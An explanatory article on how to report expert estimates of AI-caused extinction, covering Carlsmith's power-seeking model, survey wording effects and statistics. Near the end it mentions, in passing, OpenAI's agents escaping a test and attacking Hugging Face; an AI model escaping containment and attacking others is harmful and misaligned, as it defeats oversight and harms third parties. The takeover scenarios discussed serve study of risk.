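# How to report expert disagreement about the probability of an AI catastrophe

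## What the estimates are and how far apart they lie

Experts disagree about how likely artificial intelligence (AI) is to cause a disaster on the scale of human extinction. Researchers, forecasters and company heads have put numbers on that risk for more than a decade, and such a number is known in the field as p(doom), for "probability of doom". The term seems to have started in 2009 in a comment on LessWrong, an online forum, and became widely known in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4. It reached a much larger audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a public warning and an online panic followed as millions of people learned that leading researchers routinely calculate the odds of extinction, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

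The estimates range from near zero to near certainty. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, is reported to put the risk at 99% or higher. David Thorstad, a philosopher, put it at 0.00002%, or one in five million, by 2070. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, gives no figure but rates the risk below that of an asteroid strike.

Sources report different figures for Yampolskiy's estimate. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites him at 99%, and Altchek, in *Why this AI researcher thinks there's a 99.9% chance AI wipes us out*, at 99.9%. The figure is 99.99% in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) and 99.999999% in TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity*. All four are close to certainty, but the chance they leave humanity ranges from one in a hundred to one in a hundred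 million, a factor of a million.

Yampolskiy's own words are less numerical. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, the figure "99.99 and many more nines" comes from Fridman, the host, in his introduction. When Fridman asks for the probability that superintelligent AI will destroy human civilization, Yampolskiy first asks over what period. Fridman suggests a hundred years. Yampolskiy replies that keeping such a system safe would mean writing the most complex software ever made, without a bug, on the first try, and having it stay free of bugs for a century. He compares this to building a perpetual motion machine, a comparison he also made on the podcast Triggernometry (2026). His claim is also conditional on someone building general superintelligence, a system better than all humans in every domain. It is therefore safer to report his view as "nearly certain, if anyone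 builds superintelligence" than as a specific percentage.

Thorstad's figure has a much clearer origin. He was one of twelve reviewers who gave their own numbers in response to a 2021 report by Joseph Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith broke an AI catastrophe into six steps, gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier steps had happened, and multiplied the probabilities. He estimated roughly 5% by 2070 and raised this to more than 10% a year later, according to the summary *Power seeking AI and existential risk*.

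| Step (each given the ones before) | Carlsmith | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build capable AI that plans and understands its strategic position | 65% | 75% |
| They have strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% | 20% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 0.1% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do great damage | 65% | 30% |
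| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 0.5% |
| That loss amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 98% |
| Product | about 5% | about 0.00002% |

Thorstad was the more confident of the two that the technology would arrive. The two products differ by a factor of about 230,000, mostly because of two steps: the difficulty of building safe systems (a factor of 400) and the jump from damage to permanent loss of power (a factor of 80). Thorstad raises a related objection in a later paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). Instrumental convergence is the claim that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as self-preservation and power. Thorstad argues that the case for catastrophe needs a strong version of this claim and that none of its leading defences establishes one.

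Two other reviewers, Nate Soares and Daniel Kokotajlo, worried that the method could lead to what they called a multi-stage fallacy. When someone splits an event into many steps and lowers each probability a little, the product falls a lot, and the calculation leaves out routes to disaster that skip a step. Soares put the overall risk above 77% and Kokotajlo put it at 65%. All twelve reviewers had read the same report and were considering the same period, so differences in the question cannot explain much of the gap between these two estimates and Thorstad's. Like Thorstad, one anonymous reviewer gave a very low estimate, below 0.001%.

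LeCun states the risk as a comparison, and each attempt to convert it into a percentage has given a different result. The campaign group PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values* gives his estimate as "less likely than an asteroid". TechRadar puts it below 0.01% (one in ten thousand), but a common estimate of the risk that an asteroid ends humanity this century is below one in a million, a ceiling a hundred times lower. Field describes his view as effectively zero. More recently, according to Axios, LeCun has said that any guess is a wild one and that the risk is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". That comparison is even harder to convert, because there is no agreed probability for nuclear war either. He clearly thinks the risk is low, and in Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026) he calls extinction fears "extremely destructive" and wrong. An accurate report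 would repeat his comparison and leave out the percentage.

### What kind of number this is

An insurer who says that 2% of houses in a district will flood next year can point to past floods, but no such record exists for AI catastrophes. Someone who gives a figure of 5% here is stating a degree of belief, that the event is about as likely as drawing one of five red balls from an urn of a hundred. Axios says there is no scientific way to determine the odds. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of modern AI, says that people who offer such probabilities are "really just making a wild guess", and he offers 10% to 20% himself. These positions are consistent, because a listener can still learn from a rough number that Hinton takes the danger far more seriously than LeCun does, which the word "possible" would not convey. Some critics think nobody should make these forecasts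 because there is so little evidence for them. Critics who act on that belief are missing from every list of estimates, and many of them are sceptical about the risk.

Events will do little to settle who was right. We can check a weather forecaster who says "70% chance of rain" by collecting a few hundred such days and seeing whether it rained on about 70% of them. With an AI catastrophe, there is only one outcome to compare the estimates with, and if it is extinction, nobody will be left to make the comparison.

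If no catastrophe has happened by 2100, that will be very weak evidence for an estimate of 1% over one of 20%. The first estimate implies a 99% chance of that outcome and the second an 80% chance, so the outcome favours the first by a factor of only 99/80, or about 1.24. It would barely help to decide between Thorstad's 0.00002% and an estimate of 1%. It would be strong evidence only against very high estimates, such as 99%, which implies a 1% chance of survival. It would not test a conditional claim like Yampolskiy's if nobody had built superintelligence by then.

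### Uncertainty and disagreement

One person's uncertainty and a disagreement between people are separate things, though writers often use the word "uncertain" for both. Suppose two experts, Anna and Ben, each say 50% because neither has any idea what will happen. They are as uncertain as two people can be about a yes-or-no event, but they agree completely. If Anna instead says 1% and Ben says 99%, neither is very uncertain, but they disagree almost as much as they could. The average is 50% in both cases, so someone who hears only the average cannot tell whether both experts are unsure or one of them must be badly mistaken. More research on the question itself may help if both are unsure, but if they are confident and opposed, it makes sense to ask first what Anna believes that Ben does not.

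A range given by one expert can also be mistaken for disagreement between experts. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has given 10% to 25%, but this range reflects how exact he is willing to be, not how far his colleagues' estimates are from his. Hinton has at times given two estimates, above 50% as his own impression and 10% to 20% after allowing for the views of others. The second estimate already accounts for some of the disagreement between experts. A survey that collects such adjusted answers will show less spread than one that asks people to set other opinions aside.

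### Which disaster?

Extinction means that no humans are left alive. In the main forecasting studies, a catastrophe means a disaster that kills more than 10% of humanity, today over 800 million people. Severe disempowerment means that people survive but permanently lose control of their future, to a degree comparable with extinction. The AI Impacts surveys group it with extinction as a single outcome.

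These outcomes partly overlap. Every extinction is also a catastrophe, so nobody can consistently give extinction the higher probability. Disempowerment, however, could happen without any deaths, and a plague that killed a fifth of humanity might leave the survivors fully in charge. One respondent could therefore consistently answer 1% for extinction, 4% for a catastrophe and 6% for extinction or severe disempowerment. If a compiler records only her 1% and only the 6% from a colleague who shares her views, the two will wrongly appear to disagree.

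Informal usage is even looser. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Yampolskiy distinguishes existential risk, where everyone is dead, suffering risk, where everyone wishes they were dead, and what he calls ikigai risk (after the Japanese word for a sense of purpose), where machines do all the work and people's lives lose meaning. He adds a case in which humans live on in safety "like animals in a zoo". Some people would call a world in which humans were disempowered but their welfare was rising fast a success. *Quick polls on AGI doom* points out that many longtermists (people who give great moral weight to the far future) would count it as an existential catastrophe, because humanity would have lost most of its potential.

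Lists of p(doom) values tend to obscure these differences. Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, estimated in 2023 that there was about a 50% chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and about a 20% chance of an AI takeover. Compilers often print only the 50%, beside other people's figures for extinction. PauseAI acknowledges that the contributors to its list use different definitions and often leave out the time horizon, but it still ranks their estimates on a single scale, together with survey averages, the risk from ten pulls of the trigger in Russian roulette and the yearly risk of a shark attack. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* includes a similar warning about comparing its entries directly.

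Conditions matter as much as definitions. If a person thinks there is a 50% chance that AI reaches human level by some date, and a 20% chance of disaster by then if it does, her overall figure is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10% (leaving aside disasters from weaker systems). She could honestly report either 20% or 10%. Some gaps, however, are too large for a condition to explain. Thorstad's 0.00002% includes his 75% chance that the technology arrives. Assuming it does raises his figure only to about 0.00003%, so he and Yampolskiy really do disagree.

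### Five answers, measured several ways

Once every expert has estimated the probability of the same event, by the same date and under the same condition, we can put their answers in one list and describe it. Suppose five experts answer 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 90%.

The median is the middle answer when all are in order, here 5%. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by how many there are, here 116.1 divided by 5, or about 23%. Four of the five experts said less than that, and three of them said 5% or below. The mean is that high because one expert said 90%, which contributes 18 of the 23 percentage points. Differences between very low answers barely affect the mean. If the lowest answer changed from 0.1% to Thorstad's 0.00002%, the mean would fall from 23.22% to 23.20%, and the median would not change.

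A percentile is the value below which a given percentage of the answers fall. With only five answers, percentiles depend partly on the convention used to calculate them, but the usual one puts the 25th percentile at 1% and the 75th at 20%. The span between them, the interquartile range, holds the middle half of the group. It leaves out the 0.1% and 90% answers, which helps if extreme answers are mistakes but misleads readers if the extremes are the main thing to report.

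Differences between small probabilities are easier to see as ratios. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 0.1% and 1% are one order of magnitude apart, and the whole group, from 0.1% to 90%, spans a factor of 900, or almost three orders of magnitude. On an ordinary axis from 0% to 100%, the three lowest answers fall within the first twentieth of the line and appear to agree. A logarithmic scale gives equal space to equal ratios, so the step from 0.1% to 1% is as long as the step from 1% to 10%. This separates the low answers but compresses the high ones. The distance between 20% and 90% is shorter than the distance between 0.1% and 1%, and 99% is hard to distinguish from 99.999999%. A logarithmic scale also cannot show an answer of exactly zero.

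Odds deal with the crowding at the top. They are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not.

| Probability | In words | Odds | Odds as a number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 to 999 | 0.001 |
| 1% | 1 in 100 | 1 to 99 | 0.01 |
| 5% | 1 in 20 | 1 to 19 | 0.053 |
| 20% | 1 in 5 | 1 to 4 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 9 in 10 | 9 to 1 | 9 |

The two measures are almost the same for small probabilities but differ greatly near certainty. A probability of 99% is odds of 99 to 1, while 99.999999% is odds of about a hundred million to 1, so the extra nines in the reports about Yampolskiy make a large difference in odds.

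### Where the figures come from

Surveys of published researchers, such as those by AI Impacts, question people who have written papers for the leading AI conferences. In forecasting tournaments, such as the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, subject specialists and superforecasters (people chosen for their record of accurate short-term forecasts) debate and revise their answers. Standing panels question the same group repeatedly, so a change in the results is more likely to reflect changed minds than changed membership. Polls of safety specialists, often conducted informally at a conference or on a forum, reach people who have thought hard about the danger, many of whom chose their work because it worried them. Personal statements come from interviews, posts and podcasts, in which speakers choose the event and date their estimate covers, or specify neither.

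## How the question and the choice of respondents shape the spread

Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the risk of human extinction at about 50%. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70%, but this may not mean he is more worried, given the details in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Irving gave no time horizon, so his figure may cover ten years or all of the future. Williams meant the next three years and assumed no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. If he thought there was an even chance of regulation or a slowdown, and that either would remove the danger for those three years, his overall figure would be 35%, below Irving's.

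A question that asks for a probability needs to specify the event, the date by which it must happen, any condition the estimate assumes, and the form of the answer. Otherwise, respondents have to guess. If two polls differ on these points, part of the gap between their results may come from the questions rather than from what people believe.

Studies use "catastrophe" for events of very different sizes. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over three rounds in late 2025. They gave 18 of the risks a more than 10% probability of a catastrophic outcome within five years, where catastrophic meant something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. A cyberattack that killed nobody could meet that definition. The main forecasting studies set the threshold at the death of a tenth of humanity, which is about 800 times as many deaths.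 NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reduced the 18 results to a single 10% chance of catastrophic harm and reported it soon after Hinton's 10% for the death of all humans. NDTV gave the definition, but a reader who skims for numbers will see 10% twice and may miss that the two figures describe different events.

The condition mattered in that study too. The 18 risks were above 10% when the experts assumed business as usual, but only five stayed above 10% when the same experts assumed practical safeguards.

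### Percentages and odds

The form of the answer can matter more than any of this. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and also surveyed college graduates, most of them from the United States and Britain. When these graduates gave the probability of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes another version of the question, in which respondents first read examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". The median was about one in 15 million, nearly six orders of magnitude lower.

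FRI changed both the examples and the format, so the result does not show which change caused the difference. Readers debated this in the comments on FRI's announcement, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. One called the effect anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen, and pointed out that it works in both directions. A percentage draws people towards the range from 1 to 99, much as the lightning example draws them towards one in several hundred thousand. Another thought the examples had probably mattered more than the switch to odds. Neither median is a better measure of what the graduates really believed. Most of them probably had no figure in mind before FRI asked, and formed one using the examples and format they were given.

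The implications for experts are less clear. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys of published AI researchers, doubts that the researchers' real estimates are tiny. She argues that someone who believes 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, not 5. She also notes that many researchers give 10% or 50%, which nobody would reach by rounding up from a millionth. These are good arguments against rounding, but they do not rule out anchoring, which affects people who have no figure to round. Her better evidence is that researchers who have thought a lot about the effects of very advanced AI give similar or slightly higher numbers than the rest. If the high figures came only from never having considered rare events, more thought should have lowered them. But people who worry about a subject tend to think about it more, so the comparison is not conclusive.

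### Four wordings in one survey

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 AI Impacts survey, which randomly assigned each respondent one of three versions of a question about the probability of human extinction or severe disempowerment. A fourth question asked every respondent to assume that high-level machine intelligence (machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers) will exist at some point, and to divide 100% among possible long-run outcomes. These ranged from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of the worst.

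| Wording | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| "Extremely bad" outcome of high-level machine intelligence, answers adding to 100% | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |

The third row is odd. Losing control of AI systems is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways together. Yet its median was twice as high, and its mean was about three points higher. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The gap is about 2.7 standard errors (a standard error is the typical size of a chance difference, given the group sizes and the scatter of answers), and the 2022 survey showed the same pattern, with means of 15.7% and 20.5%. More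 likely, respondents gave higher probabilities because naming a cause makes a disaster easier to picture.

Adding a deadline of 100 years lowered the mean by less than two percentage points, which could be chance, and did not change the median. Researchers may expect nearly all of the danger to come within a century, or many of them may not have considered the deadline.

Grace and colleagues regard the four results as mostly consistent, which is fair for the medians. The share of respondents who gave at least 10% varied more. It was 38% on the fourth question and between 41% and 51% on the other three. A journalist could therefore accurately write either "over a third of AI researchers" or "more than half" from the same survey.

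Other parts of the same survey were far more sensitive to wording. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* by 2047, but did not give the same chance for every *occupation* until 2116. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports a similar gap in the 2024 survey, with 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations. Grace and colleagues cannot explain the gap. They also found that people who named the year in which the chance would reach 50% put it 17 years away, while people who gave probabilities for fixed years implied 34. They conclude that even the combined answers may be a poor guide to the truth. These questions were about timing, but the same people also supplied the extinction figures.

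### The boxes people have to fill in

Asking respondents to make their answers add up to 100% makes very low probabilities awkward to report. Suppose a respondent thinks the chance of an extremely bad outcome is 0.001%. To report that, she has to enter 0.001 in one box and use decimals in at least one other to make the total come to 100. Most people will use whole numbers. If she does, she has to choose between 0, which means the outcome is impossible, and 1, which overstates her view a thousandfold. Grace writes that she would not be surprised if many of the 0% and 1% entries stood for tiny fractions of a percent.

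She adds, correctly, that this hardly affects the averages. If every 1% in the data were really zero, the mean would fall by less than one percentage point. But it does affect any description of the spread. Someone who puts the probability at one in 200 and someone who puts it at one in a million may have entered the same number, so the survey cannot show how far apart the sceptics are, and a chart with a logarithmic scale would mostly show how they rounded their answers.

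The same instruction may also have lowered the high answers, because people who divide 100 points among outcomes see that each point for disaster has to come from another outcome. The fourth question had the lowest mean of the four, even though it assumed that the technology would exist and covered at least as wide a range of disasters as the others, both of which should have raised the figure. Question order may also have contributed, because the extinction questions came at the end.

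Round numbers are also hard to interpret. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that 5% often means "small chance, don't know". Axios reports that inside AI companies, a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. If so, two colleagues who say 5% and 10% may differ in which number they habitually use for uncertainty, rather than in how likely they think a catastrophe is.

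The answer options in a survey can also influence the responses. A 2021 survey of safety researchers listed fourteen percentages below 10% and only two above 90%, with the low ones first. A critic objected that such a list suggests to people that a low answer is normal. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, polled an audience at Harvard University using options tilted the other way. The lowest of their seven ranges was "under 5%", and the other six covered everything above. To calculate averages, they treated each answer as the middle of its range, so anyone who chose the lowest range counted as 2.5%. This would have multiplied Thorstad's estimate of 0.00002% by 125,000.

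Some polls offer verbal answers instead of asking for a number. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews asked 103 researchers how plausible it was that an AI system able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4% chose "very plausible", 33.3% "somewhat plausible" and 7.8% "not at all plausible". Respondents to such a poll don't have to invent a figure, but readers can't convert the answers into probabilities, because someone who puts the risk at 2% and someone who puts it at 40% could both call it "somewhat plausible".

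An open question can produce a different result again. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reported 3,718 researchers' answers to "What worries you most about AI?" Only about 3% raised existential risk, though a larger group mentioned the control of future systems. This is compatible with half of all researchers giving extinction or severe disempowerment a 10% chance. A driver who thinks there is a small chance of a fatal crash this year may still say that rent worries her most. The 3% figure measures how often the subject comes to mind first, and it would be a mistake to report it as the share of researchers who take the risk seriously.

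### From lost value to extinction

The description of an event can also change after the survey is over. In 2021 a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its pessimism about AI, polled people working on long-term AI safety at half a dozen organisations, and 44 replied. He asked, among other things, how likely it was that the future would be "drastically less" valuable overall than it might have been, because AI systems did not do what their deployers wanted or intended. The mean answer was about 40% and the median 30%. He did not ask about extinction.

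A comfortable future under the control of machines could fit that description without anyone dying. One reader could not tell whether "drastically less" meant losing a large fraction of the possible value or just a vast absolute amount. On the second reading, a future 99.9% as good as possible might qualify. The survey's author replied that he had meant a large fraction.

The title was "Existential risk from AI", which people outside the field are likely to read as a threat to humanity's survival. Soon after the results came out, a reader compared them with about fifteen earlier estimates from a database. One of these, from a 2008 conference, covered only extinction by 2100. He warned that most of the estimates were not directly comparable, but said he would mostly compare them anyway. Lists of p(doom) values go further and omit the wording of the question, so "40%" looks like the chance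 that safety researchers give to everyone dying.

Respondents can make the same mistake when answering. A second survey of safety researchers, from about the same time, asked 75 respondents about an "existential catastrophe due to AI". The organisers defined this to include cases in which people survive but fall permanently and drastically short of what they could have achieved. The question also covered deliberate misuse of AI, so its results should have been higher than those of the first survey, but they were lower, with a median of 10% and a mean of 23%. One of the organisers thought that some people might have read "existential catastrophe" as "extinction" despite the definition.

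The choice of respondents explains part of that gap. In the first survey, 27 people named their employer, and five of them worked at MIRI. Those five had a mean estimate of 80%, while the other 22 had a mean of about 28%. Including the five raised the mean of the whole group to about 37%. In the second survey, only one of the 43 people who named an employer worked at MIRI.

### Who was invited and who answered

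AI Impacts invites everyone it can reach who published at six leading AI venues in the previous year, to avoid picking respondents by their views. In 2023 it had 20,066 email addresses, of which 18,459 worked, and 2,778 people answered at least one question, a response rate of 15% according to AI Impacts. For the 2024 survey, Portfolio reports 19,874 invitations and 2,052 replies, or about 10%. After AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 respondents remained, and 1,489 of them answered a version of the extinction question.

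Researchers at the companies that build the most advanced systems are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the six venues. It is hard to say which way this biases the result. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* reports that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic has put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%; Irving and Williams have given much higher estimates. But employees who speak to the press about extinction are not a random sample of their companies' staff. The same is true of the twelve current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic whose interviews the nonprofit Palisade Research has published. Palisade found them through its own contacts and, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, acknowledges that they are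 not representative and that people from safety teams are over-represented.

Safety leaders give much higher figures than published researchers. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small invitation-based meeting for leaders of work on existential risks, polled attendees before the event. Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25% and the mean was 34%. None of them answered below 5%, the median among published researchers in 2023, and nine answered 70% or more.

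That question covered every cause and did not mention AI. One respondent attributed most of their probability to the effects of technological progress, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Respondents also disagreed about what counts as disempowerment. One put extinction below 10% but thought disempowerment a significant possibility. Another would not call it disempowerment if considered human preferences still had a major influence. So 25% is a poor estimate of AI risk even for this group, although AI is clearly the main concern of many of its members.

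Even perfect wording would not fix the selection of respondents. People come to lead work on existential risk because they have concluded that the risk is large enough to deserve a career. One critic estimated that the guests represented perhaps 30% of the thinking about AI safety, and objected that the organisers had given them memos by prominent members of the same circle to read. An organiser replied that many guests had probably answered before reading any. The poll is useful evidence of what one influential community thinks, but it cannot show what people who know a lot about AI think, because those who studied the danger and found it small had little reason to be there.

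The Harvard audience was even less like a panel of experts. In March 2026 about 180 people came to a public lecture by Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, on his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin and Soares matched the answers of 89 people who completed a poll both before and after the talk. Only 10 of them called themselves experts, and 13 were retired. Before the talk their mean answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers who had answered nearly the same question in 2023. Kestin and Soares list several possible reasons for the difference, whose effects one poll cannot separate: the audience had chosen to come, the answers were ranges, AI had advanced since 2023, and they had asked people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

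An hour later the mean was 56.9%, six points higher. Of the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject, nine chose a higher range and none chose a lower one. None of the ten self-described experts chose a higher range, and two chose a lower one. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some people may have felt pressure to report a higher risk after a talk that argued for one. Whatever the reason for the change, the average depended heavily on when people were asked.

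### The objection that the questions are loaded

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take AI Impacts' 2023 survey but declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some questions, respondents had to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at every task, which not every AI researcher accepts, and he thought that almost any answer to these could support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that most respondents were analyzing the risks carefully, and would rather see money go to research that assesses each risk and benefit.

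His point about assumptions is correct for the fourth question in the table above, but it does not explain the headline figures. The three extinction questions do not assume that such machines will exist, and the answers to them were, if anything, higher. His wider complaint is harder to dismiss, because researchers who have never thought about extinction may take a request for its probability as a sign that sensible people put it above zero. FRI's experiment shows how much the form of a question can affect people's answers, at least when they are not specialists.

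Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it, because the questions did not say how extinction would happen. Other critics object that AI Impacts has received funds from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a major threat to humanity. Grace replies that funding for this work has been easy to find, so there is little incentive to please anyone, and that much of the money raised for the survey goes to paying respondents to reduce bias. She also argues that people used to claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and that even rough guesses are enough to refute this.

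AI Impacts replies more fully to the concern about non-response. The 2023 invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it, so people giving up halfway cannot have left worried researchers dominating the results. AI Impacts also looked at respondents who had given little or very little thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was 5%, the same as for all respondents, which is strong evidence that committed safety advocates did not produce the figure.

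It does not deal with the opposite possibility, that firm sceptics recognise the survey and stay away, as Dietterich did. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who did not want to take part a link to explain why. Of the thousands who did not reply, twelve used it. Two of them gave as one reason that they did not want such research to help slow AI progress or draw attention to long-term risks. Twelve people are far too few to estimate how common this motive is.

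A low response rate biases a result only if researchers' opinions are correlated with whether they answer. Paul Christiano tried to estimate the size of this bias in a comment on Grace's post. Suppose that a share *p* of all researchers give a probability of at least 10%, and that they are *r* times as likely to answer as other researchers. Their share among the answers will then be *rp* / (*rp* + 1 − *p*). If the survey shows 40%, the true share is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6*r*), which is 25% when *r* = 2.

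| How often worried researchers answer, compared with others | True share behind a survey result of 40% |
|---|---|
| Three times as often | 18% |
| One and a half times as often | 31% |
| Equally often | 40% |
| Two-thirds as often | 50% |

Christiano thought a factor of three was implausible for a survey presented as being about AI progress. The largest differences he saw between groups of researchers, such as academics and company staff, were a factor of about one and a half, so he expected the truth to lie between roughly 30% and 50%. Another commenter, who has run surveys, was unpersuaded, pointing out that leading medical journals refuse surveys with response rates below about 60%, and proposed inviting fewer people and paying each more. Grace answered that she had tried paying $100 the year before and that, if anything, fewer people had replied.

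Christiano's range seems a reasonable working assumption, though it rests on his judgement about *r*, which nobody has measured. The broad finding still holds, since even 18% of AI researchers would be a large minority. But the range is too wide to support a claim such as "more than half of AI researchers".

### People who will not give a number

Dietterich refused to answer the questions. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at the company Hugging Face, also received the 2023 invitation and did not answer, but she told Scientific American that she generally ignores requests for extra work from people she does not know. Van Erven's answers are in the data, although he now thinks the exercise was a mistake. A response rate does not capture these differences, because it counts Dietterich and Mitchell as nonrespondents and van Erven as a respondent.

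Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects to the predictions themselves. She told Scripps News that scientific claims have to be falsifiable "precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments". Recording her estimate as 0% would be wrong, because that is also a prediction about extinction, and a very confident one. But leaving her out would add to the shortage of critics in lists of estimates.

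The simplest remedy is to count refusals as an answer. Suppose that 100 researchers open a survey, 80 give a number, and 20 choose a box marked "I do not think a probability is meaningful here". If 40 of the 80 say 10% or more, a report that 40 said 10% or more, 40 said less and 20 declined to estimate is more accurate than the usual headline that half of researchers see at least a one-in-ten risk. Someone who needs a single share can give a range, from 40% if none of the 20 would have said 10% or more when pressed, to 60% if all of them would have. The survey has to include the box from the start, because nobody can tell afterwards whether people who gave no number objected to the question or were busy. In interviews and lists, a compiler can print the refusal and its reason where the number would go.

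Reluctance can hide high estimates as well. Some safety researchers say they are uneasy about giving their real figures in public because a high number makes a person sound like a crank. One noticed that he had twice unintentionally given unusually low estimates to people he expected to put off. Anonymous polls reduce this pressure, which is another reason not to mix their results with public statements.

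### What has to travel with the number

A reader can judge a quoted figure from six facts: the event, the date by which it would happen, any condition, the population surveyed, the response rate and the year of fieldwork. The table lists these for four polls that reporters could easily treat as answers to the same question. For the AI Impacts surveys, it uses the version of the question with no deadline and no named mechanism.

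| Poll and fieldwork | Event | By when | Condition | Who answered | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, autumn 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment, caused by AI | No date | None | Published AI researchers, 15% response | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | The same | No date | None | Published AI researchers, about 10% response | 10% | 18.3% |
| Summit on Existential Security, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, any cause | 2100 | None | 59 attendees who agreed to publication | 25% | 34% |
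| Harvard lecture, before the talk, March 2026 | Extinction or severe disempowerment, caused by AI | No date | AI companies largely unimpeded | 89 of about 180 in the audience | 40–60% range | 50.5% |

Reporters most often leave out the year of fieldwork or replace it with the year of publication. AI Impacts collected its latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, during the alarm over Coxon's resignation. The respondents answered before that resignation, and a year and a half before OpenAI's agents escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face. A reporter who calls their median of 10% the current view of AI researchers is therefore guessing. All six facts fit into one sentence: in December 2024, researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, about one in ten of those invited, gave a median probability of 10% that AI will at some point, with no other condition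 stated, cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power.

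## What the median, the mean and the share above a threshold each say

The researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median answer of 10% and a mean answer of 18.3%, according to Portfolio's summary of AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Both figures correctly summarize the same answers to the same question. Someone reporting the survey can use either one, or give the share of researchers whose answers reached a chosen threshold. The choice matters because readers often see only one of these figures and take it for the view of the whole field.

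### One survey, three headlines

In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the general question, with no deadline and no named cause, had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The middle 90% of its 1,321 answers ran from 0% to 70%. Across the three extinction questions, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. All three of these headlines would fit the results:

| Headline | Statistic | Question it answers |
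|---|---|---|
| "Typical AI researcher sees 5% risk" | Median | Which answer stands in the middle when all are in order? |
| "AI researchers' average risk estimate is one in six" | Mean | If we picked a researcher at random and accepted her figure, how likely would the disaster be? |
| "About half of AI researchers see at least a 10% risk" | Share above a threshold | How many researchers reach a line that somebody has chosen? |

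The mean is three times the median because answers can be much further above the median of 5% than below it. An answer of 0% is five points below the median and one of 70% is 65 points above it, so it takes thirteen answers of 0% to offset one of 70% and keep the mean at 5%.

In the December 2024 results, most of the mean came from the more worried half of the researchers. Portfolio reports that the 1,489 respondents had a mean of 18.2% across all three versions of the question, and that 51% of them gave at least 10%. The other 49% answered below 10%, so they contributed at most 4.9 points to the mean (0.49 × 10). The 51% therefore contributed at least 13.3 points, nearly three-quarters of the mean.

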